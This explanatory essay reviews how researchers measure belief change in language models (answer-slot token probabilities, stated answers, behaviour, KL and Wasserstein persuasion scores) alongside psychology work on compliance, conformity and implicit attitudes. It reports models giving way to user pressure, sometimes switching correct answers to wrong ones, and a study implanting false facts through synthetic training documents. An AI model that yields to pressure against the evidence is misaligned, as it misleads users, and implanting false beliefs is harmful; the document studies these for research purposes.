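# Token Probabilities, Stated Answers and Behaviour as Measures of Belief Change in Language Models

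## What would count as a language model changing its mind?

A language model is a program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with extra training in answering people. When a user argues with one, it often changes its answer. The model may have updated its view because the argument was good, which psychologists would call acceptance, or it may only be going along with the user, which they would call compliance. Researchers measure the change in three main ways, which often give conflicting results. They read the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, ask the model for its view and its confidence, or watch what it goes on to do.

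### An argument about elves

In one conversation from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the elves in *The Lord of the Rings* are immortal. They told it to answer yes or no with a confidence score from 0 to 5. It answered yes. The scripted user replied that he believed they were not, and the model answered "Yes, 5". The user then argued that Tolkien's elves are ageless rather than immortal, since they can die in battle or of grief, and the model's reply began "No, 4". Its reply to one more message, about elves who die violently in *The Silmarillion*, began "No, 5".

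Judged by its stated answers, the model switched at the second message, with a brief dip in confidence. Huang and colleagues instead asked the bare question again after each message, in a separate prompt that allowed only "Yes" or "No", and measured the probability of the first word of the reply. By that measure, the model switched at the third message. In another of their dialogues, about whether a remark on the alt-right is implicitly hateful, the two switches were three messages apart. The model kept opening its replies with "No" while explaining why the remark might well be hateful.

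They did not test the model's behaviour on the elves, but one could do so by giving it a tool for building a Tolkien quiz and checking which answer it marks as correct. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of this kind for moral and political questions, where each available action implies a stance. The paper illustrates this with a model that supports veganism and then has to choose a restaurant.

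In the elf case, the model wrote that elves can die in battle or through extreme grief both before and after it gave way. Its account of Tolkien's elves barely changed, and the main difference was in whether it called them immortal. None of these measures would show this from the one question alone.

### Tokens, probabilities and training

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and if the model is any good "Louisiana" gets a high score and "banana" a low one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

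p(token) = e^(logit of that token) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

A program then picks a token, either at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most probable one. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again.

Under softmax, the difference between two tokens' logits equals their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "Yes" has a logit of 4 and "No" a logit of 2, the log-odds are 2, so "Yes" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "No". If those are the only permitted answers, "Yes" has a probability of 88%.

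Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these calculations. Pre-training on a huge body of text yields a base model, which only continues documents. Instruction tuning, on examples of requests with good responses, makes it answer people, and developers usually follow this with training on human preferences. These later stages change the probabilities a good deal. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the later training multiplied the top answer's lead over the runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The released models typically gave their top answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, far above the share they got right, so they were badly calibrated.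 A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. When a released model gives an answer a probability of 0.97, that is the chance that it will write the answer, and only a rough guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

### A definition, and what it leaves out

Geng and colleagues define a shift in stated belief as a change in the distribution of answers once some context has come before the question:

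p(answer | question) → p(answer | question, context)

For behaviour, they replace "answer" with "action". In the elf conversation, the context consists of the user's arguments and the model's own replies, so "No, 4" was already in it when the model wrote "No, 5".

Under this definition, belief change comes in degrees. A fall from 95% to 55% is a much larger change than a fall from 51% to 49%, even though only the second changes the most probable answer. The definition also doesn't require anyone to argue with the model. Geng and colleagues found that Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions after merely reading long texts. Yao and colleagues found that even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which asserts nothing about the answer, makes B more probable, though it would be odd to call that persuasion. The definition identifies the change to be explained,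 but it doesn't settle whether the model updated or merely went along with the text.

It also describes a change that lasts only as long as the text is there. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish two ways a model's beliefs could change over time. Training can alter the weights, or the model can take in new information from the prompt while the weights stay the same. A standard model carries no memory from one conversation to the next. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about persuasion. In its experiments, a model with unchanged weights answers a factual question wrongly when the prompt includes a persuasive passage and correctly when the passage is removed.

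This helps resolve a discrepancy in Huang and colleagues' study. Their appendix describes the separate yes-or-no check as a repeat of the question without the persuasion. That can't be literally right, because with fixed weights and no argument in the prompt, the model would compute the same probabilities as at the start, and any difference the check found would be noise. The body of the paper gives a more plausible account, in which the researchers left only the check's own question and answer out of the later conversation.

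Belief changes made by retraining a model's weights are often sturdier than those made by text in its context. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They used either a persuasive system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, or further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the false fact for granted. With both methods, the model used the false temperature in practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the false facts over four turns, the prompted model often abandoned them, while the retrained model mostly kept them, except for some of the most outlandish ones. Slocum and colleagues call this a difference in belief depth. An argument in a chat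 resembles the prompt more than the retraining, so there is some reason to expect its effects to be shallow too, although they did not test that.

Persistent memory makes the distinction between a change within a conversation and a change to the weights slightly less clear. If an assistant saves notes from one conversation and reads them in the next, a change can carry over while the weights stay the same.

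### One distribution, read in different ways

Token probabilities and stated answers are often not independent measures. When a model has to answer immediately with a single token, its stated answer is sampled from the token probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 70%, someone who asks the question a hundred times will get about seventy yeses, and can estimate the probability by counting them.

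This matters because some companies sell access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), estimates from repeated sampling correlated with the true next-token probabilities at 0.71 with one sample, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. Probabilities can also predict the text. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters just before the model answered, then let it continue, always taking the most probable token. The letter it wrote agreed with the reading at least 98.5% of the time, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that if every option has its own single-token label, the probability of a label equals the total probability of all the continuations that commit to that option, so reading one token can be enough.

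This relation breaks down for longer answers. "New York" and "New Orleans" may begin with the same token, so a high probability for "New" doesn't settle which city the model will name. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token is only an upper bound on that of the complete answer. The wording of the prompt also affects the probabilities. In the elf conversation, the user asked for a yes or no followed by the model's thoughts, whereas the separate check allowed only one word. Each prompt has its own distribution, so it isn't very surprising that the results differed at the second message.

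Reasoning causes a larger gap, because many current models write out a train of thought before they answer, and the probabilities at the end depend on what they wrote. Probabilities measured before the reasoning describe how the model would answer without it. The procedure in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) is to stop the reasoning at some point, sample many continuations from there and count the final answers.

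Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reported probability came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. They therefore distinguish the model (the weights) from an instance (the weights plus a particular text in the context). Two instances can hold different views even if nobody has argued with either, so in a single before-and-after comparison, random variation can look like persuasion.

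A model can also be asked about itself. In the answer "Yes, 5", "Yes" answers whether elves are immortal, and "5" answers how confident the model is. The model draws both tokens from a distribution, but the reported confidence need not match the probability of "Yes". A model can put 99% on "Yes" and report a confidence of 3, or answer "Yes" on some runs and "No" on others and report a 5 each time.

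### What belief could be

Whether any of these readings measures belief depends on what belief in a model would be. Some philosophers think models have no beliefs to measure. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contrasts a New Yorker giving directions, who has thoughts about actual places, with a model that processes statistical relations among encoded tokens, and says this difference suggests that models lack the implicit beliefs behind human speech. On that view, the model in the elf conversation changed its output but not its mind, and no experiment on the outputs could show otherwise. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to a related argument, that a system which only predicts the next word can't know anything. They think this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least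 some of the time. They set aside the worry about meaning, so their response doesn't answer it.

A more permissive tradition treats belief as a disposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that people believe a claim if they are inclined to act in ways that would get them what they want if that claim and their other beliefs were true. Applying this to a model requires some idea of what the model wants. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, assume less and look at whether a model endorses a claim, offers reasons for it and draws inferences from it. They persuaded some models to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, partly by getting them to agree that friends should trust each other. They conclude that such commitments did not behave like core beliefs under pressure, but stop short of concluding that the models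 have none.

A dispositionalist would count a new answer as evidence of persuasion only if the model's answers to related questions changed accordingly. The elves example would probably fail this test, because the model should say that a sword can kill Legolas both before and after the argument.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour is enough. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. In 2024 they could add that models have few ways of acting at all, a point that has weakened now that researchers can give them tools and watch what they choose. Their proposal is to look inside, for an internal representation of truth that meets four standards, each a matter of degree:

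- **Accuracy**: what researchers decode from it is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence**: it respects logic and survives rephrasing, so that a high reading for "Paris is in France" goes with a low one for "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity**: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use**: the model relies on it to produce its output, so that tampering with it changes what the model writes.

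High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe, a classifier meant to read truth from a model's internal activity, is detecting truth. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that had scored above 80% on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had evidently learned something other than truth. On this account, an argument persuades a model when it shifts the internal representation and that shift produces the new answer. If the answer changes but the representation does not, the model has gone along with the argument without being persuaded. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what rules such a representation should follow over time, so the account defines belief more fully than it defines a proper change of belief.

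Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts what it does. They turn this into a statistical test. For each case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, they ask a model for 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two coarser judgements and 13 decisions, including bets at stated odds. They then suppose that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all of them. For each decision,

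log-odds of choosing the action = α + β × (log-odds of z), with β above zero

so that a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. If the model has something like a belief, its answers to some of the questions should reveal z, and z should predict the rest.

The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index that generalises AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, the stated probability alone captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs together, which is evidence against dismissing what models report as uninformative.

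Although nobody argued with the models in these experiments, a researcher could easily do so, then ask all 16 questions again and check whether a single shifted probability still predicts the answers. If the model's stated probability has changed but its bets have not, an interpretationist cannot identify a single belief that has changed.

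## How do psychologists tell a changed attitude from a changed answer?

Social psychologists have faced the same problem with people since the 1950s. Someone who voices a new opinion after hearing an argument may now believe it, or may want to please whoever made the argument, and they can use the same words in either case. Psychologists mostly change the circumstances or the kind of question and check whether the person still expresses the new opinion.

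### Compliance, identification and internalization

Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes an experiment he published in 1953. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their views, then wrote essays giving their own opinions. He strongly encouraged one group to agree with the speaker and promised them an attractive reward for doing so. The other group had much more freedom. The first group's essays conformed more, but questionnaires before and after showed that the second group's attitudes had changed more, so judging the two methods of persuasion by the essays would have favoured the less effective one.

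Kelman soon found the split between public conformity and private acceptance too simple. Religious converts, for instance, change their beliefs, but the new beliefs depend heavily on outside support. He distinguished three processes. In compliance, people go along to gain reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they adopt a view because it is part of a relationship that matters to how they see themselves. In internalization, they adopt it because it fits the values they already have. Acceptance, in which a view keeps guiding answers and actions after the speaker has left, is closest to internalization.

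Each process should produce a different pattern of answers, and Kelman tested this in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker was presented as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires: one whose answers the speaker would see, one that only reminded the student of the speaker, and one with neither feature. Among students who had heard the powerful speaker, the change of opinion depended on whether the speaker would see their answers. With the attractive speaker, it depended on being reminded of the speaker, and with the credible speaker it depended on neither. The first questionnaire alone could not have distinguished compliance from internalization.

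### Judging lines in public and in private

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. Students working alone got under 1% of the answers wrong. Asch then put each of his 123 subjects in a group whose other members were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer out loud. The subject, who spoke next to last, answered wrongly 36.8% of the time on those rounds. About a quarter of the subjects never followed the majority, and a similar number followed it on at least eight of the 12 rounds.

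In a smaller variation, 14 students arrived "late" and had to write their answers down while the others called theirs out. Errors fell to 12.5%, and none of these students followed the majority to its most extreme mistakes. The written answers weren't quite private, since all but one student assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheet with the others' answers. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that around two-thirds of the effect came from answering in front of the group.

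The remaining errors need another explanation. Deutsch and Gerard had already supplied one in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, which drew on Asch's earlier reports. They distinguished normative influence, which is pressure to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, which is the use of what other people say as evidence about how things are. A trusted measuring instrument can also exert informational influence, but not normative influence, because it has no expectations to meet.

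Asch's subjects faced social pressure, but they could also treat the others' answers as information. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate these two influences with several versions of the task, each with 24 chances to follow a wrong majority. Subjects made 7.08 such errors on average when face to face and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and answered by button. The second figure is still far more than people make alone, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that subjects were also treating the others' answers as information. Some of the subjects behind partitions hadn't grasped that they were anonymous, so social pressure probably still caused some of their errors.

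In another version, also behind partitions, the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, and errors rose to an average of 12.47. Seven of the fifteen subjects mentioned an obligation to the others. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rise to normative influence. That may not explain all of it, because a prize for accuracy also gives each person a reason to think the others are trying hard. Committing to an answer beforehand greatly reduced errors. Behind partitions, subjects who first wrote their own answer on an erasable pad made an average of 3.90 errors, and those who wrote it on a signed sheet made 1.38.

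According to OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance. So if someone still gives the new answer in private, that is decent evidence that they have accepted the view. It is not evidence that the view is right, since a subject who came to believe the majority about the lines would be wrong.

### Why private answers can still mislead

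Other sources of error remain even when people answer in private. People tend to describe themselves as they would like to appear, which psychologists call social desirability bias, and anonymity doesn't entirely remove it. They also tend to agree with statements more or less regardless of content, a tendency called acquiescence. Questionnaire designers counter this by reversing some of the items, so that a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the scale.

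Demand characteristics are cues in an experiment that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. The psychiatrist Martin Orne, who popularised the term in 1962, had noticed how obliging volunteers were. Some added up random digits for hours, tearing up each finished sheet, because an experimenter had asked them to. Persuasion experiments are especially vulnerable because most participants who are asked for an opinion, given an argument and then asked again can work out which answer the researcher wants.

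In 1971, Edward Jones and Harold Sigall proposed a remedy called the bogus pipeline. They connected participants to a machine that supposedly read their true attitudes from tiny muscle movements. To make it convincing, they first had it appear to detect opinions that participants had already given on a questionnaire, which the researchers had secretly copied. Then they asked participants to predict what the machine would show on new questions. Participants had less reason to lie if they believed the machine would expose them. In a study that Sigall published with Richard Page the same year, white students described Black Americans less favourably when connected to the machine than when they filled in ordinary ratings. This suggests that the machine made them more honest, although students who thought they were being tested for prejudice might also have overstated it.

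### Ratings and reaction times

Another remedy is to replace explicit measures, in which people report their attitude, with implicit measures, in which psychologists infer it from how people perform a task that doesn't require them to report it.

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, used both kinds of measure on the same 83 people. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan migrants. For the explicit measure, participants placed Straattaal and standard Dutch on a 100-point slider from "without migration background" to "with migration background". They put Straattaal 45 points closer to the migrant end than standard Dutch.

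For the implicit measure, participants took the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced. It relies on the fact that people sort things faster when categories they associate, such as flowers and pleasant words, share a response key than when insects and pleasant words do. One version of the Straattaal test ran as follows:

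- Block 1: participants sort words, pressing the left key for Straattaal (*doekoe*, money) and the right key for standard Dutch (*geld*, also money).
- Block 2: they sort first names, left for people without a migration background (Thomas) and right for people with one (Samira).
- Blocks 3 and 4: words and names alternate. The left key now serves for Straattaal and for names like Thomas, the right key for standard Dutch and for names like Samira.
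- Block 5: they practise the names with the keys swapped.
- Blocks 6 and 7: words and names alternate again, but now Straattaal shares a key with names like Samira.

Someone who associates Straattaal with migrants should be quicker in the last two blocks than in blocks 3 and 4. The scoring drops responses under 400 milliseconds or over ten seconds, adds 600 milliseconds for each error and then computes, in essence:

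D = (average time in blocks 3 and 4 − average time in blocks 6 and 7) ÷ standard deviation of the times

With averages of 900 and 700 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 250, D is 0.8. The participants averaged 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong association.

The two measures therefore agreed for the group as a whole but hardly at all for individuals. People with extreme slider scores were only slightly more likely to have extreme IAT scores, and the correlation of 0.19 was weak enough that it could have arisen by chance.

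Implicit and explicit measures often agree only weakly. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) cites correlations between them ranging from 0.07, for attitudes to approaching and avoiding things, to 0.70, for American political parties. The median is 0.38 in very large samples, and was 0.14 in the experiments pooled for the meta-analysis. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 14% for a correlation of 0.38 and 2% for 0.14. The measures tend to agree more on subjects people have thought a lot about, and less on sensitive subjects such as race.

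### What else changes when the implicit score does

To find out whether an implicit attitude causes anything, researchers have to change it and see what follows, because correlations can't show causation. Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that had tried to change implicit scores, for instance by pairing concepts in new ways, giving people a goal or taxing their mental resources. Several approaches changed the scores, but the average effects were below 0.3 standard deviations. Effects on explicit measures were generally smaller, and most effects on behaviour were trivial.

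Forscher and colleagues also tested for mediation, which here means that a procedure changes behaviour by changing the implicit score, as it should if implicit attitudes drive behaviour. They found no evidence of this in the 63 samples with enough data, or in the 187 samples that allowed the same test for explicit attitudes. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations while hardly changing the implicit score.

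There are good reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Only 3% of the samples had more than one session of treatment, most participants were white students, and many of the behavioural measures rested on a single act. Forscher and colleagues also describe an experiment on newly formed opinions, outside their own sample, in which researchers credited policy proposals at random to Democrats or Republicans. The party label seemed to change explicit attitudes by changing implicit ones, even five days later. Psychologists have also revised a similar conclusion before. A 1969 review found that explicit attitudes predicted behaviour poorly, but better measurement and theory, including the Theory of Planned Behavior, later restored psychologists' confidence in them.

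Implicit scores can also change when attitudes don't. Some of the pooled studies told participants to fake the test, which people can do if the instructions are specific enough. Procedures that gave people the goal of reducing their bias lowered scores by 1.07 standard deviations in studies where participants had taken the test beforehand, and by 0.23 where they hadn't. Forscher and colleagues don't settle on a reason for this difference, but one possibility is that taking the test beforehand gave participants practice at controlling their scores.

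### Is the implicit attitude the truer one?

People who report no racial preference often show one on an implicit test, but the result may not reflect what they really think. Defenders of the test can point to behaviour. *A Diffusion Model Approach for Understanding the Impact of 17 Interventions* lists friendliness in interracial encounters, medical decisions and hiring discrimination among the things that implicit measures have predicted. But the correlations are small: the earlier meta-analyses that Forscher and colleagues compare give averages between 0.10 and 0.28, and their own figure is 0.09. One contributor to The Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?* accepts that the IAT is unfit for diagnosing individuals, but argues that it can still be used to make predictions that matter socially. That is reasonable, since a weak tendency can add up over a large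 population.

Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020) criticises implicit tests as unreliable. It cites correlations of about 0.4 when people retook a test within a few hours, 0.22 to 0.30 when they retook it over a few days, and only about 0.2 between two similar race Implicit Association Tests (IATs) in one session. Scores this inconsistent are a weak basis for telling anyone what they really think.

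However, unreliability also weakens the case for two separate attitudes, because noise pulls correlations down:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In Forscher and colleagues' data, scores before and after the procedures correlated at 0.35 for implicit measures and 0.74 for explicit ones. If we treat these as reliabilities, the observed correlation of 0.14 corresponds to a true one of about 0.28. This probably overcorrects, since the procedures will have disturbed the scores, but some of the apparent gap between implicit and explicit attitudes is likely to be noise. Answers to plain questions are noisy too. Oldenhof and colleagues asked 83 participants before and after the tasks whether they used Straattaal, and 21 gave inconsistent answers, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

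Forscher and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that implicit associations are a "scar" left by ideas that often occur together in a society, and that they have little influence on what anyone does. The Straattaal results fit this fairly well. Users averaged 0.84 on the IAT and non-users 0.97, which isn't a reliable difference, yet users rated the language about 21 points more favourably. A high score may only show that someone knows who tends to speak it. Forscher and colleagues admit that the scar account doesn't explain why implicit and explicit measures agree so much better on some topics than on others. Still, nobody seems to have shown that the implicit score deserves more trust than what people say, and it looks more like a noisier measurement of something related.

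### Agreement between methods

These disputes are about construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a test of it that requires at least two traits and two methods. Suppose researchers measure attitudes to immigration and to vegetarian food, each with a rating scale and an IAT. The two immigration measures should correlate, and so should the two food measures (convergent validity). Those correlations should also be higher than the correlation between the two rating scales, which use the same method to measure different attitudes (discriminant validity). If the two rating scales correlate at 0.5 and the two immigration measures at only 0.15, the ratings probably reflect people's habits with rating scales more than their views on immigration.

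Agreement between two methods is better evidence when the methods have less in common. If they are nearly identical, their agreement shows only that the measurement is reliable. A language model's token probabilities and its one-token answers will tend to agree whatever they measure, so their agreement is weak evidence. It would be more informative to compare the model's stated answer about baking temperatures with a program it writes for a smart oven.

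### What carries over to language models

Oldenhof and colleagues also had seven language models answer the slider questions with numbers. They couldn't use the IAT, which depends on reaction times, so they used a word association test. Each prompt contained two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not, and the model assigned each word on a list to one of the names. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and the models' averages ran from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

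The word test correlated with the ratings at 0.58, three times the correlation in people, and more strongly when the prompt named the language varieties and social groups. But the human correlation compares individuals, while this one compares seven models under three instructions: to answer as a Straattaal user, as a non-user, or with no role. An instruction that shifts scores on both tasks will raise the correlation. The word test also covered only migration, so the study can't show discriminant validity. The test might be measuring how readily a model stereotypes in general.

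Oldenhof and colleagues gave the word test to 40 people. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the participant assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard Dutch word to the other. These participants had probably spotted the pattern and deliberately applied a rule. The researchers conclude that the test is indirect, which describes how researchers ask, but not implicit, which describes an automatic mental process.

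Studies of language models usually blur this distinction. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured "implicit" bias by having models fill blanks in a sentence with names from a list, and "explicit" bias by having them rate their agreement with the same kind of sentence about named groups. The models stereotyped heavily when filling blanks and only mildly when rating. But both tasks are ordinary prompts, and they differ in more than directness. A model that picked two names at random would count as stereotyping about 28% of the time on the first task, while one that always answered "neutral" would score zero on the second.

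The private questionnaire is also hard to adapt to language models. A student who leaves Asch's room keeps whatever he came to believe there, but a model normally retains nothing once the conversation is removed. Removing it therefore takes away both the argument and the audience. A researcher would have to keep the argument in the text while removing the person who wants agreement.

With a language model, it is also unclear whose attitude the researcher would be measuring. Oldenhof and colleagues found that models rated Straattaal 68 points more favourably, relative to standard Dutch, when told to answer as users of the language than when told to answer as non-users. Real users and non-users differed by about 21 points. If the models' shift resembles any of Kelman's processes, it is identification, because the opinion comes with the role.

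The case for implicit measures in people rests on a fast process that is hard to control and partly independent of the wish to look good. No comparable process separates a model's token probabilities from its one-word answer. The probabilities can seem like an unconscious attitude because they are unspoken and most users never see them, but the training that shapes how a model answers people changes them directly.

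Models that reason before answering may offer a closer parallel, since they write out something like deliberation. Oldenhof and colleagues ran their models with minimal reasoning and leave the question open. Even if the parallel holds, research on people gives little reason to assume a quick answer is truer than a considered one.

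## How is belief change calculated from token probabilities?

Token probabilities can show a change too small to alter the answer a model writes, though they may not be the model's unconscious attitude. Researchers usually measure them with an answer-slot reading. They arrange the prompt so that the next token should be the answer, then record the probabilities of the permitted answers at that point, once without the message and once with it.

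### Reading the answer slot

Yao and colleagues used prompts made up of a multiple-choice question, its lettered options, the instruction "Answer with a single letter only." and finally the word "Answer:". A reading takes four steps:

1. Fix the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D.
2. Run the model on the bare prompt and record each letter's logit at the position after "Answer:".
3. Put one sentence before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and record the logits again.
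4. Apply softmax to the permitted answers alone, so that their probabilities sum to 1 in each reading, and compare the two.

The last step, normalising over the two answers, discards the probability given to all other tokens. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, and spreads the other 0.20 over tokens such as "It". Normalising gives 0.90 and 0.10. The log-odds stay the same because both probabilities grow by the same factor. Losing the 0.20 does little harm here, but it would matter more if the model hardly ever began its reply with either word.

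Models also tend to choose particular letters or positions regardless of the options' content. Yao and colleagues therefore rotated the options so that the correct answer fell on each letter equally often. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, put each correct answer in both positions and averaged the results.

Some researchers rescale the logits before converting them to probabilities. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and read the logits of "a" and "b" after the words "My answer is:". They divided the logits by 3.3 before applying softmax, because that brought the probabilities closest to the model's accuracy. This turns a raw probability of 0.99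 into about 0.80. The leading answer stays the same, but the sizes of changes can't be compared with those in a paper that uses raw logits.

A before-and-after comparison also needs a control, since almost any added text will change the reading somewhat. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of open models. They showed each one a short moral scenario, wrote its first verdict for it ("wrong" or "acceptable"), added a line from the user and read its second verdict. One of the lines was neutral: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." At the end of the first stage of pre-training, OLMo-3 7B had an average probability of 0.46 of reversing its verdict after that line. Huang and Cai ran every scenario with each of the two first verdicts, so a model that ignored the first verdict would score 0.50. An experimenter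 who had tried only a hostile line could easily have mistaken these reversals for sycophancy.

Two invented items help compare the measures. Each has two options, the model's own answer and the answer the user suggests. On item 1, the user's message lowers the probability of the model's own answer from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of the suggested answer from 0.10 to 0.40. On item 2, the probability of the model's own answer falls from 0.70 to 0.28, and that of the suggested answer rises from 0.30 to 0.72.

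### Confidence in which answer?

Kumaran and colleagues track the model's confidence in its first choice through the conversation, whether or not it later changes its answer. On item 2, this confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.28. They also define a second measure, the model's confidence in its final choice, which rises from 0.30 to 0.72 on the same item.

Other researchers report the probability of whichever answer the model gives at each turn, rather than tracking one fixed answer. On item 2, this probability rises from 0.70 to 0.72, so the message that changed the model's answer appears to have made the model slightly more confident. With two options, the probability of the current top answer can't fall below 0.5. This makes it a poor measure of persuasion, although it may suit a user who only wants to know whether to rely on the latest reply.

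Papers call both quantities "confidence", which makes some findings sound stranger than they are. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, put short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. Their measure was sequence likelihood, the average probability per token of the whole answer:

sequence likelihood = e^(average of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens)

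A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence score of 0.6. In 23.7% of the conversations where this score rose after the persuasion, the model had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the score is unreliable, and it is unreliable for deciding whether to trust the second answer. But when the model switches answers, the scores before and after the persuasion are for different answers, so the rise doesn't show that the model came to believe its first answer more.

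Sequence likelihood can also rise when the answer stays the same. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) links sequence likelihood to how fluently a model repeats itself, and argues that "confidence" numbers are not comparable between papers that calibrate different measures under that name. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) defines "implicit confidence" as the probability of the final answer token after the model has written out its reasoning. If that reasoning already gives the answer as C, the probability of "C" can be high even if the decision was close.

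### Comparing whole distributions

A model can have more than two possible answers, and a message can shift probability among all of them. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a persuasion score that covers the whole distribution. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions with and without the message:

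KL score = sum over all answers of p(answer | question, message) × log [p(answer | question, message) ÷ p(answer | question)]

For item 1 this is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. For item 2 it is 0.37. The score is zero only if the message doesn't change the probabilities.

The score measures how far the probabilities move but not in which direction. A message that moves a model from an even split to 0.80 and 0.20 scores 0.19, and so does one that moves it to 0.20 and 0.80. An argument that backfires can therefore score as high as one that persuades. This mattered less to Du and colleagues, who wanted to find out how far models rely on the text in the prompt rather than on what they learned in training.

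They also checked whether the score is higher when a context persuades the model. Using Pythia 6.9B, an open base model, they compared contexts that led the model to repeat the context's claim with contexts that left its answer unchanged. The successful contexts had significantly higher scores for only 59% of the open questions and 34% of the yes-or-no questions. This may be partly because they approximated the distribution over answers by the distribution over the next token, across the whole vocabulary. A context that makes the model begin with "The" instead of "Paris" raises the score even if the model goes on to name Paris. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) makes a similar objection to relying on the first token and proposes a score that uses all the tokens of several sampled answers.

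To add direction, the researcher has to say where the message is supposed to take the model. The targeted persuasion score, from Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, does this with a target distribution, which usually puts all the probability on one answer:

targeted score = W(distribution before, target) − W(distribution after, target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. The researcher sets the distance between each pair of answers. In the basic version, every wrong answer is equally far from the target, so the score equals the rise in the target's probability, which is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for item 1 and 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42 for item 2. A message that moves the model away from the target gets a negative score.

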